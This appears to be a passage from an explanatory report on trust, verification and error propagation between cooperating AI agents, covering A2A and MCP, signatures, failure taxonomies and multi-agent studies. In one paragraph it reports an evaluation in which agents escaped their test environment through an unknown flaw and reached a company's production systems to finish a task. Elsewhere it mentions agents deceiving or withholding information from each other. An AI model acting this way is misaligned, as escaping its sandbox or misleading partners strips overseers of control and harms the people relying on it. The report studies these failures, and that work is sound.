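# Trust and verification between AI agents, and whether more capable models make fewer errors together

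## What must one AI agent know before it relies on another?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database and acting on its surroundings. Agents now pass work, claims and requests to other agents, sometimes at other companies, and the receiving agent has to decide what to accept. The field of trust and verification between AI agents addresses that decision by studying how mistakes arise and spread when agents work together, how one agent can check another's work, and how an agent can prove its identity, authority and past conduct. It draws on computer security, which has long dealt with messages between parties that don't know each other, and on research into language models, whose mistakes are often fluent and hard to spot.

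Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to find a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday and spend no more than €300. The travel agent has no access to airline inventories, so it sends a request to another company's booking agent. The booking agent replies that it has searched the airlines, that the best fare is €240, that the ticket is refundable, and that it has put a hold on a seat. The travel agent accepts, and the booking agent asks a third company's payment agent to charge the user's card.

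The travel agent must decide whether to believe the quote, and the payment agent must decide whether to move money when a program requests it instead of the cardholder. Between them, they face five questions.

1. Who sent this? The payment agent receives a message that bears the booking company's name, and anyone can type a name.
2. On whose authority? The user allowed her travel agent to spend €300. A bare request to charge €240 contains nothing that connects it with her permission.
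3. Did the sender run and do what it says? The booking agent reports a search and a hold. It may have skipped the search and repeated last week's fare, or its owner may have advertised one model and run a cheaper one.
4. Is the content right? The search may have happened exactly as reported, and the ticket may still be non-refundable because the agent misread the fare rules.
5. How reliable has this sender been? A booking agent whose last ten thousand quotes nearly all held good at checkout deserves a different reception from one that appeared yesterday.

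Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A message can come from the right company, with the user's full authority and a faithful log of a real search behind it, and still misstate the refund terms. An impostor can also quote the correct fare in order to get card details. The tools for checking whether a message is authentic are much older and more precise than those for checking whether it is correct.

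### Agents and their arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it may make, a memory, and a decision function π. At each step, π uses the agent's history h to choose the next action, α = π(h). The environment returns an observation o, the pair (α, o) is added to the history, and the loop repeats. The trained language model, without its prompts, tools and memory, is called the base model. Agents from rival companies may well run on the same base model.

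A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In the loop above, the booking agent's reply is added to the travel agent's history as text, one more observation alongside search results and calendar entries. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps its whole history in view, whereas agents that work together must compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. For example, the booking agent may have seen a footnote about the refund and left it out.

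Two or more agents that exchange messages, or share files and tools, make up a multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements.

Independent agents work on the task without contact, and a final step pools their results. In the researchers' version, this step joins the outputs without voting on or comparing them, so if one of three agents invents a fare, the invented fare ends up in the combined result. A centralized system has an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines what they return. The workers talk only to the orchestrator, so it has a chance to catch a bad result before using it, but every worker also inherits its misreadings. In a decentralized system, each agent can message every other, and they argue over several rounds until they agree. A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds limited exchange among the workers.

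Communication between agents adds overhead. Compared with a single agent on the same tasks, the overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers, 285% for an orchestrator with workers and 515% for the hybrid.

The travel case resembles an orchestrator with a worker, except that the travel agent cannot look inside the booking agent or give it new instructions beyond the request itself. In the experiments, by contrast, one research team set up every agent and could read everything each of them did. Most of the difficulty in the five questions comes from the travel agent's limited access and control.

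### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open standards now cover much of this communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. According to Granados (2026), it was meant to solve the problem that a model without tools can only list steps for the user to carry out. In the travel case, the booking agent might use MCP to query an airline's inventory. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as an open standard with which agents from different vendors discover each other, delegate tasks and exchange results over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. The travel agent would use A2A to send its request to the booking agent. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives a similar example of a restaurant ordering ingredients. It assigns the conversation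 with suppliers to A2A, the inventory lookup to MCP, and the checkout and payment to two further protocols, UCP and AP2.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027. The July version removed sessions. Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version, the client's name and the client's capabilities, according to the release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool's name also appears in a header, so a company's gateway can allow or block a call without parsing the message body. If a tool needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, the server notifies the client, which repeats the call with the answer attached. The new version also tightens the rules for how a client gets permission from an authorization server,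 which issues access tokens. The maintainers report close to half a billion downloads of the main software kits a month.

A2A is younger and less settled. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and a minor revision, 1.0.1, followed in May. In August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also houses MCP. More than 150 organizations nominally support A2A, but Rijo put the number of actual users at 5 of 22 AI firms in November 2026.

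The standard comes down to four objects, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sets out. An Agent Card is a public file, usually at a fixed place on the agent's own web domain, that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a state. Messages carry the conversation, and an artifact is whatever the task produced, here the quote. A task that has begun is either submitted or working. It may pause because it needs input or authorization, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. (A ninth state, "unspecified", exists only for technical reasons.)

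A2A is designed so that agents are opaque to each other. The travel agent gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but never sees the booking agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other. It also means that the "completed" status is the booking agent's own report. In the sample code Ghumare presents, the agent sends its result and then the "completed" status, without testing the result in between.

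### Hashes and signatures

Before the first message, everything the travel agent knows about the booking agent comes from the card. Someone who alters the card in transit or substitutes another can redirect the travel agent's calls to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2. Two cryptographic techniques deal with tampering, and nearly every scheme for proving things about agents builds on them.

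A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The function SHA-256 takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. If the travel agent kept the hash of the noon quote, it can check at six o'clock whether the text it has is the same. Two cards with the same fields in a different order have different hashes, so A2A defines one standard layout that both sides apply before computing the hash.

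A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message m, the signer computes the hash H(m) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone can check s against m and the public key, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key produced s for m. For an Agent Card, the publisher puts the card into the standard layout, signs it, and attaches the signature with a pointer to the public key. The client rebuilds the layout, fetches the key and runs the check, which fails if anyone has changed even one character of the payment address.

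An impostor can also sign its card with its own key, and the signature will verify. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare explains that signing protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether it wants to deal with the organization behind the key. Both signing cards and checking signatures are optional in A2A. Even a valid signature on the quote itself would show only that the booking company issued the words "€240, refundable", and the ticket could still be non-refundable.

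### What the protocols leave open

A2A only partly handles authority. If the payment agent lacks permission for a charge, it can move the task into the state that calls for authorization, and the request passes from the booking agent to the travel agent and then to the user. But according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. An A2A request also has no field for the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent infers the skill from free text. A gateway that could block a tool call by name under MCP therefore can't do the same for a skill under A2A. AGNTCY builds identity software and has an interest in this gap, but its description is based on the text of the specification. The usual proposal for filling the gap is delegation tokens, which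 are signed records of permission that one agent has passed to another.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data platform, moved three specialist agents behind the A2A protocol. They reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check the answer. They would choose A2A again, which suggests they think extensions can fill these gaps.

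A2A provides the least information about past reliability. A card describes skills by names, tags and examples, all of which the publisher writes, and the standard defines no common registry where a client could look up an unfamiliar agent. The travel agent can learn from the exchange that the booking agent offers refundable fares, but not whether past customers got their refunds.

### Trust, trustworthiness and three ways to be wrong

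A receiver trusts a sender to the degree that it relies on the sender for some purpose. The sender's trustworthiness is how often its claims and actions turn out as they should. A receiver can trust a sender more or less than the sender's trustworthiness warrants. For example, a travel agent that accepts every quote from a careless booking agent trusts it too much. If the booking agent is nearly always right, a travel agent that re-checks every fare itself trusts too little and wastes the time it was supposed to save. Better prose from the booking agent can also raise trust without any improvement in its accuracy.

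A wrong quote can have different causes. The booking agent may have made an honest mistake, such as reading an old fare as a current one. It may have deceived the travel agent, for instance by hiding a cheaper flight that pays its owner no commission. Or someone else may have sent the message. A signature lets the travel agent detect an impersonator, provided it already knows the key for checking the signature and the signing key stays secret. A signature doesn't prevent the booking agent from deceiving the travel agent, but the booking company cannot easily deny a quote it signed. Nor does it reveal an honest mistake, which someone can find only by checking the fare.

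Current practice is weak even against impersonation, the problem for which the best tools exist. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, describes people routinely giving agents their own passwords, which may make it hard for a service to tell the agent from the human. Many agents also carry long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who holds them and so don't identify the holder. The post treats these as old problems with known remedies, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. Some basics are still unsettled, however. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public what would count as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should last longer than a single task.

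### Two expectations

Better models may make most of these errors less common. A stronger base model would read the fare rules correctly, mention the footnote when it hands over the quote, and notice when a price looks too good. It would also need less help, so some handoffs would disappear. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Average scores rose with the capability of the base model, both for agents working alone and in all four arrangements of several agents. The models date from 2025, and current ones are far stronger. But greater capability can't remove the handoff to the booking company, because that company holds the airline contracts and the travel agent doesn't.

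On the rival view, the errors come from the structure of the interaction, and preventing them requires dedicated infrastructure. The travel agent lacks information that greater intelligence would not supply. If a forged message matches a genuine one word for word, no agent can tell them apart from the text alone, but it can by checking a signature. The experiments also give this view some support, since arrangements without a central check tended to spread errors further than those with one. Greater capability may even worsen the problem of authority. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with a legitimate task found an unknown software flaw and escaped their test environment. They then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them finish the task.

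If agents fail each other because their models aren't capable enough, putting a better model into the same arrangement should reduce failures between agents at least as fast as it reduces each agent's own mistakes. If the structure is at fault, those failures should persist after the upgrade and fall when someone adds a check, a signature or a record. Each view could be right about some of the five questions. Better models seem likely to help with correctness but do little for identity and authority. Checking by other agents falls somewhere in between, because it also depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If strong models tend to do so, a second agent that approves the booking agent's quote adds much less assurance than its benchmark score would suggest.

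## Where do errors between agents arise, and how do they spread?

The view that structure causes most failures between agents rests largely on one catalogue, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces of agents working together on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and sorted the faults they found into 14 failure modes. Each trace records the messages and tool calls of one run. The traces came from seven frameworks, software packages that set the agents' roles and speaking order. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, the programmer and the reviewer.

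Experts separately labelled some of the same traces. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so different people can apply the categories in much the same way. A language model then labelled the full set of more than 1,600 traces, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77. The shares below come from the latest version, from October 2025.

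| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
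| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one design failure, a user asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new word each day, and the agents wrote one with a fixed word list. In a case of misalignment, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor never asked, and the logins kept failing. In a verification failure, the reviewer checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

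Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. ChatDev, running on GPT-4o, completed 8 of 32 small programming projects (25.0%). Clearer role descriptions raised this to 11 (34.4%). A new arrangement, in which work continued until a lead agent confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few projects, luck may account for part of the gain. In AG2, a better prompt raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 84% to 89%, while a new arrangement of agents helped with GPT-4o but hardly at all with GPT-4. Structure therefore matters even when the model stays the same, but the repaired ChatDev still failed on most projects.

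### What the shares imply about better models

Later papers often draw a stronger conclusion from MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites it for the claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the base model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites it as a reason to invest in redundancy and voting instead of more capable agents. The 79% comes from an early version of MAST, based on about 200 traces, in which the first two categories made up 41.8% and 36.9% of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeats those figures, but the two categories now total 76.5%.

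MAST classifies every failure as a problem of design, misalignment between agents, or verification, and has no category for failures caused by a model's limited capability. Failures that a stronger model would have avoided are counted in those three categories too, so the percentages can't show how many failures came from how the agents were organised and how many from the model itself.

A label records only where a failure appeared. The four most common modes are repeating a step, acting against one's own reasoning, not knowing when to stop, and disobeying the task. They account for 53% of the total, and an agent working alone can do all four. Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and failing to ask for clarification are much closer to what people usually mean by a coordination problem, and together they account for less than 10%.

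Most failed runs also carry several labels. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) counted design failures in 58.1% of the published traces, misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%, although only 75.3% had any label. A trace with at least one label therefore had failures from 2.2 of the three categories on average, and the labels don't show which of them made the run fail. The shares also depend on the setup. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs from tests of when an agent should consult a stronger model, and it cautions that several misalignment modes can occur only where agents communicate. On programming tasks, consultations that the agent had not chosen itself led to many cases of ignored advice.

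The only way to show whether a more capable model would remove a failure is to put one into the same arrangement of agents. Cemri and colleagues expect that better base models won't be enough, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. This is reasonable, but their repairs don't test it, because they changed the structure and kept the model. If a clearer prompt fixes a failure, a model that needs less guidance might have avoided it too.

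### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In a larger study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues varied several parts of the system one at a time, including the model. They ran 7,300 tasks from medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, multi-step lookup and programming. In the usual setup, three, five or seven agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers, reasons and stated confidence, and could revise over up to five rounds. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, well below the current frontier.

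Of these runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those went beyond the first round. The team classified these 3,211, using a small OpenAI model for most of the labelling. To test the categories, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates before seeing any labels, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of the categories.

A single debate could contain several kinds of error. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 3,046 debates (94.9%), reached a faulty consensus in 2,677 (83.4%), coordinated badly in 1,702 (53%), misused tools or evidence in 1,430 (45%) and reasoned badly in 1,390 (43%). The sixth category, poor communication, is defined narrowly and covers faults such as weak challenges to another agent's reasoning. The most common specific faults were sticking to a wrong reading of the question after a correction (62.1%) and agreeing too early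 (59.6%).

Pitre and colleagues then compared failed debates with 500 that reached the right answer, leaving out the programming tasks.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Bad coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Bad reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. The researchers conclude that success depends on whether the agents recover from mistakes, not on whether they make them.

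This conclusion follows partly from the method. "Failure to recover" means that the group didn't find or keep the better answer after a chance to correct itself, which describes almost any debate that ends with a wrong answer. In addition, the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not told the outcome. The researchers interpret only the large gaps.

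Their data on majorities, however, suggests that groups usually failed because too few members knew the answer. More capable or better informed agents would help with that. In 40.6% of debates, the majority was wrong before any agent had seen another's answer and stayed wrong, and in 3.6% a right majority turned wrong. About 92% of the wrong endings therefore began with a wrong majority. In 20.7% of all debates, discussion turned a wrong majority into a right answer. In 13.5%, an agent that began with the right answer was in the minority and lost. Even together with the majorities that turned wrong, these losses account for at most two in five of the wrong endings.

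Giving agents access to retrieved documents helped most, cutting the failure rate on multi-step lookup questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference to failures overall, but minorities with the right answer lost more often, in 17.7% of debates instead of 11.4%. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made agents switch answers back and forth less but didn't reduce failures.

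In the model comparison, groups running on Qwen-14B failed more often on general-knowledge questions than groups running on an open-weight GPT model, mainly because their answers drifted. But the rates of early agreement, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not differ significantly. This gives the structural view some support, though the comparison covered only modest models and one kind of question. The study also leaves out agents that work through shared files and tools, as agents do in much of their practical work.

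### How an error travels

An agent in a working team often sees only what the previous agent passed on, whereas every agent in a debate sees the original question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back from the visible symptom to the original fault, which lay a median of five recorded hops earlier. In 85 runs, the error had crossed from one part of the system into another. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the state of the task and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it. Invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, although the second figure rests on only ten cases. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialist workers, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

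An error also becomes harder to spot as it passes from agent to agent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked invented facts as they passed from a researcher to an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The probability that one went undetected rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last, probably because the analyst still has the raw notes, while the reviewer receives a finished text whose analysis already relies on the invented fact. If so, checks are most useful early in the chain.

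Agents differ measurably in how they respond to a wrong input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how agents amplify, weaken or correct errors that reach them, and combined the estimates to predict how errors would spread through the system. Across three Qwen base models and six arrangements of agents, their predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with how errors actually spread, against 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents' responses. The spread of errors thus depends heavily on how individual agents handle their inputs, and a better model might well handle them better.

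The Salesforce study *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the case of the travel agent and the booking agent. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. Unlike in MAST, which assumes a shared goal, some agents had reasons to mislead each other. The models were among the strongest of mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found 20 failure modes, and no agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

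One lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted and reported "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. An agent preparing an antitrust case wrote that nobody had provided an expert report, but a colleague it never contacted had the file. Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often did nothing useful with it. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a warehouse list showing the item in stock, but it gave up on the purchase.

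The test design partly explains this result, because in many scenarios only one agent had the document or web access, so the others could not check for themselves. The researchers also claim only that these failures occur, and they give no rates for comparing models. Still, the lack of access is realistic, and a stronger model would not have fixed it. The surrounding system forced the checks that did take place, such as an automatic comparison of two results.

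### Long chains

Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability p, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The chain then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 67% of the time.

Halving the error rate to 1% raises the success rate to 82%. But people tend to give better agents longer tasks, and a 40-step task with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 67% of the time, just as before. When the error rate p is small, the success rate depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of errors in n steps, which is 0.4 in both cases. A more capable model therefore makes the chain more reliable only if its error rate falls faster than its tasks grow.

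If a checker inspects every step and catches 80% of the errors, and the agent repairs all of those, the rate of surviving errors per step drops from 2% to 0.4%. The 20-step chain then succeeds 92% of the time (0.996^20). Without a checker, the model's error rate would have to be five times lower to do as well. The 92% figure assumes that the checker rejects no correct work and that its misses are unrelated from step to step. The second assumption is doubtful if the checker runs on the same model as the agents and shares their blind spots.

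Real systems break the formula's assumptions in two ways that make it too pessimistic. First, errors cluster on hard tasks. If half the tasks had no errors and the other half had a 4% error rate per step, the average would still be 2%, but 72% of the 20-step chains would succeed instead of 67%. Second, some errors don't spoil the result, as the successful debates show. An error that misleads later agents has the opposite effect, because it makes a repair less likely.

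### Errors in the handoff

The error rate p has so far covered everything that can go wrong. It combines two probabilities: a, that an agent makes an error in its own work, and h, that the recipient gets an incomplete or misleading version of a correct result or misunderstands it. If each of ten steps ends in a handoff, the last one to the user, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − a)^10 × (1 − h)^10. This again assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the chain fail.

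When a is 2% and h is 1%, 26% of runs fail. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors of its own but handoff errors stay the same, the failure rate drops to 11%. The agents' own errors alone would then spoil 2% of runs, and handoff errors alone would spoil nearly 10%, so further improvement in the agents' own work would achieve very little. If the new model also made a tenth as many handoff errors, 3% of runs would fail.

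The two views differ mainly on whether h falls along with a. Some handoff errors look like ordinary mistakes, such as a careless summary or a misread instruction, and a better model should make fewer of them. Others arise because the sender doesn't know what information the receiver needs, or because a company won't let its agent share that information.

The 1% is only an illustration. Rong He estimated the real rate from 1,012 MAST traces with countable handoffs. If each briefing goes wrong independently with probability q, misalignment should appear in 1 − (1 − q)^k of the runs with k handoffs. With a separate baseline for each framework, the best fit was a q of 6.1%, or about one briefing in sixteen. At ChatDev's median of 14 handoffs, that rate would produce misalignment in 59% of runs, close to the 62% in the data.

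That estimate is probably too high. Runs that go wrong tend to loop, which adds handoffs and makes handoffs look more dangerous than they are. The rate falls to 2.3% if we count only agents that drifted off the task or ignored input. The evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs also comes mostly from one framework, Magentic-One, and the models that produced the traces are old. Even so, if every misunderstanding caused a run to fail, a rate of 2.3% per handoff would cause about a fifth of ten-step runs to fail.

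### Pooled results

Errors can accumulate even when agents work in parallel and hand nothing to each other. Suppose n agents each write one part of a report, a final step joins the parts, and one wrong part makes the whole report wrong. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, shows that the report is then at most n times as likely to be wrong as a single agent's part.

If each of n agents errs with probability p, independently of the others, all the parts are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the pooled result fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is at most np, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The pooled result therefore fails at most n times as often as one agent. With three agents that each err 10% of the time, it fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent.

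The bound of n holds even if the agents' errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one agent errs is never more than the sum of their individual chances. The factor approaches n when errors are rare and seldom coincide. If all the agents always failed on the same reports, the pooled result would fail no more often than one agent, and the factor would be 1. Shared errors therefore do less harm than scattered ones when results are pooled, but more harm when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

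A checker that catches a share d of the errors before the parts are combined lowers the bound to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, a reviewer that catches half the errors of three such agents cuts the failure rate from 27.1% to 14.3%.

The comparison favors the single agent because it does only one part of the job. If it wrote all n parts with the same error rate for each, it would fail as often as the team. Dividing the work raises the risk only if the parts are harder to get right in isolation, or if a single author would have noticed that two of them are inconsistent. The bound does not apply to the factor of 17.2 that Kim and colleagues measured for independent agents, because that factor compares error rates on whole tasks.

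## Do more capable models make fewer mistakes when they work together?

One way to test whether handoff errors fall as models improve is to give a model the same problem twice, once whole and once split between two copies that can only exchange messages. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, did this with 32 puzzles and 11 models. They define the collaboration tax of a model M on a task T as

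tax(M, T) = s_solo(M, T) − s_pair(M, T).

Here s_solo is the average score of one agent that sees the whole problem, and s_pair is the average score of two copies that see half each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average covers 50 runs. If a model scores 0.95 alone and 0.80 as a pair, the tax is the difference, 0.15.

There are three types of puzzle. In spatial puzzles, such as mazes, each agent sees about half of the map. In relational puzzles, each agent knows some of the links in a network, such as half of the parent-child links in a family tree. In constraint puzzles, each agent knows some of the conditions that a solution must meet, such as half of the calendars for a set of meetings. Neither agent has enough information to solve the puzzle alone. The agents talk until one declares the task finished or they reach 50 exchanges, and a program then gives full or partial credit. The lone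 agent may revise its answer once, because paired agents can revise theirs while they talk.

Five of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini). The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. Their average scores were as follows.

| Task family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
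|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

The middle column is a control in which one agent received both halves, in the same partial form that a pair would get, and had to combine them. This lowered the score by at most 0.05, so the models could merge the halves without much trouble. Between 80% and 86% of the tax appeared only when two agents had to merge them through conversation.

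### What strong models still lose

The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs, and in all three families the loss was smaller for more capable models. Sun and colleagues report no exceptions to this pattern, but their chart sorts the models by the size of the loss, so it would be unlikely to reveal any. The weakest models' results are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.575 when given the whole problem, although the researchers wanted puzzles that any of the models could solve alone. Some of the apparent failure to collaborate may be difficulty with the puzzles themselves.

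The pattern is clearer among the strongest models, which lost less than average when they worked in pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a drop of 0.062, compared with an average drop of about 0.22 across all eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and 0.869 as a pair, a drop of 0.076. On the constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both did better in pairs than alone.

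A comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that handoff errors fall with capability, but more slowly than an agent's own errors. Alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 5.5% of the available credit and GPT-5 missed 0.6%, a drop of almost 90%. The extra credit lost by working as a pair fell by less than a fifth. A pair of GPT-5 agents therefore missed eleven times as much credit as one GPT-5 agent, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the factor was 2.4. The GPT-5 pair still missed less credit overall than the Claude pair, but nearly all of its remaining errors came from working as a pair. A comparison of two models on easy puzzles can't establish a general rate.

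### Where the conversations go wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes, and the themes into four stages of a good conversation.

In the grounding stage, the agents make only claims they can trace to something one of them saw. On a street map, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns while copying out its half, which added several walls that weren't there. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route around them.

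Querying means asking the partner for a specific missing fact. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues but never asked for one, and they got 1 of 12 entries right.

To integrate information, an agent writes out the combined picture before it proposes an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze skipped this step. They agreed on the first move, and then one of them declared the task finished.

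In re-derivation, the receiving agent works through the proposed answer for itself before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent wrote out a combined map with a wall in one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation in the same message. Retracing the route would have exposed the contradiction, but its partner had no chance to do so.

About two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these stages, and 13% had all four. The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Agents had to cite the source of every quantity, ask one specific question in their second message, write out the combined state before a proposal, and recompute the partner's answer before accepting it. This recovered 38% of the tax, give or take 14 percentage points. The first three instructions alone recovered only 10%. The conversations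 got shorter, from 18.2 turns to 15.9, although the agents wrote over 40% more text in total.

Sun and colleagues infer that the failures come from behavior rather than ability, since a prompt could not have fixed a lack of ability so easily. As with the repairs to ChatDev, that doesn't settle whether a better model would help, and GPT-5's small tax suggests that strong models often ask, combine and recompute without instructions. The pairs in the prompt experiment were probably weak, since they averaged only 0.40 before the change, compared with 0.62 for all eleven models. The prompt might help a strong pair less. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the paper reports a rise of 0.079 in the average score in one place, but the scores it lists elsewhere, for 31 of the tasks, imply a rise of 0.037.

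### Unequal partners

An agent often can't choose which model its partner runs on. Sun and colleagues paired three strong models with GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 0.352 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Strong model | With its own copy | With GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 to 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 to 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.718 to 0.728 |

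The ranges show the effect of who speaks first. Every mixed pair scored above the midpoint between its two members' scores, so the strong agent made up for part of its partner's weakness. But the weak partner removed nearly all the difference between the strong models. GPT-5 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.13 when each worked with a copy of itself, but by only about 0.01 when each worked with the weak partner. If this holds more widely, an AI travel agent that deals with a careless booking agent would gain little from using a better model. Three pairs are too few to tell whether it does, and the researchers offer the result only as proof that the pattern can occur.

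The comparison of one agent with two half-informed copies comes from an earlier maze study, *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). It also found that models that solve mazes alone do worse together, and that most of the loss disappeared when a strong model started the conversation and then handed over. Sun and colleagues' pairs showed no such benefit from having the strong model speak first. The order made little difference for two of the strong models, and the pair with GPT-5 did better when the weak model spoke first.

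How much a weak member hurts a team may depend on how the team is organized. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. Mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model when an orchestrator directed the work, but 2 points above them when the agents debated as equals. In a debate, the other agents can overrule a weak one, whereas an orchestrated team depends on each worker for its part and on the orchestrator for everything.

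### When extra agents help

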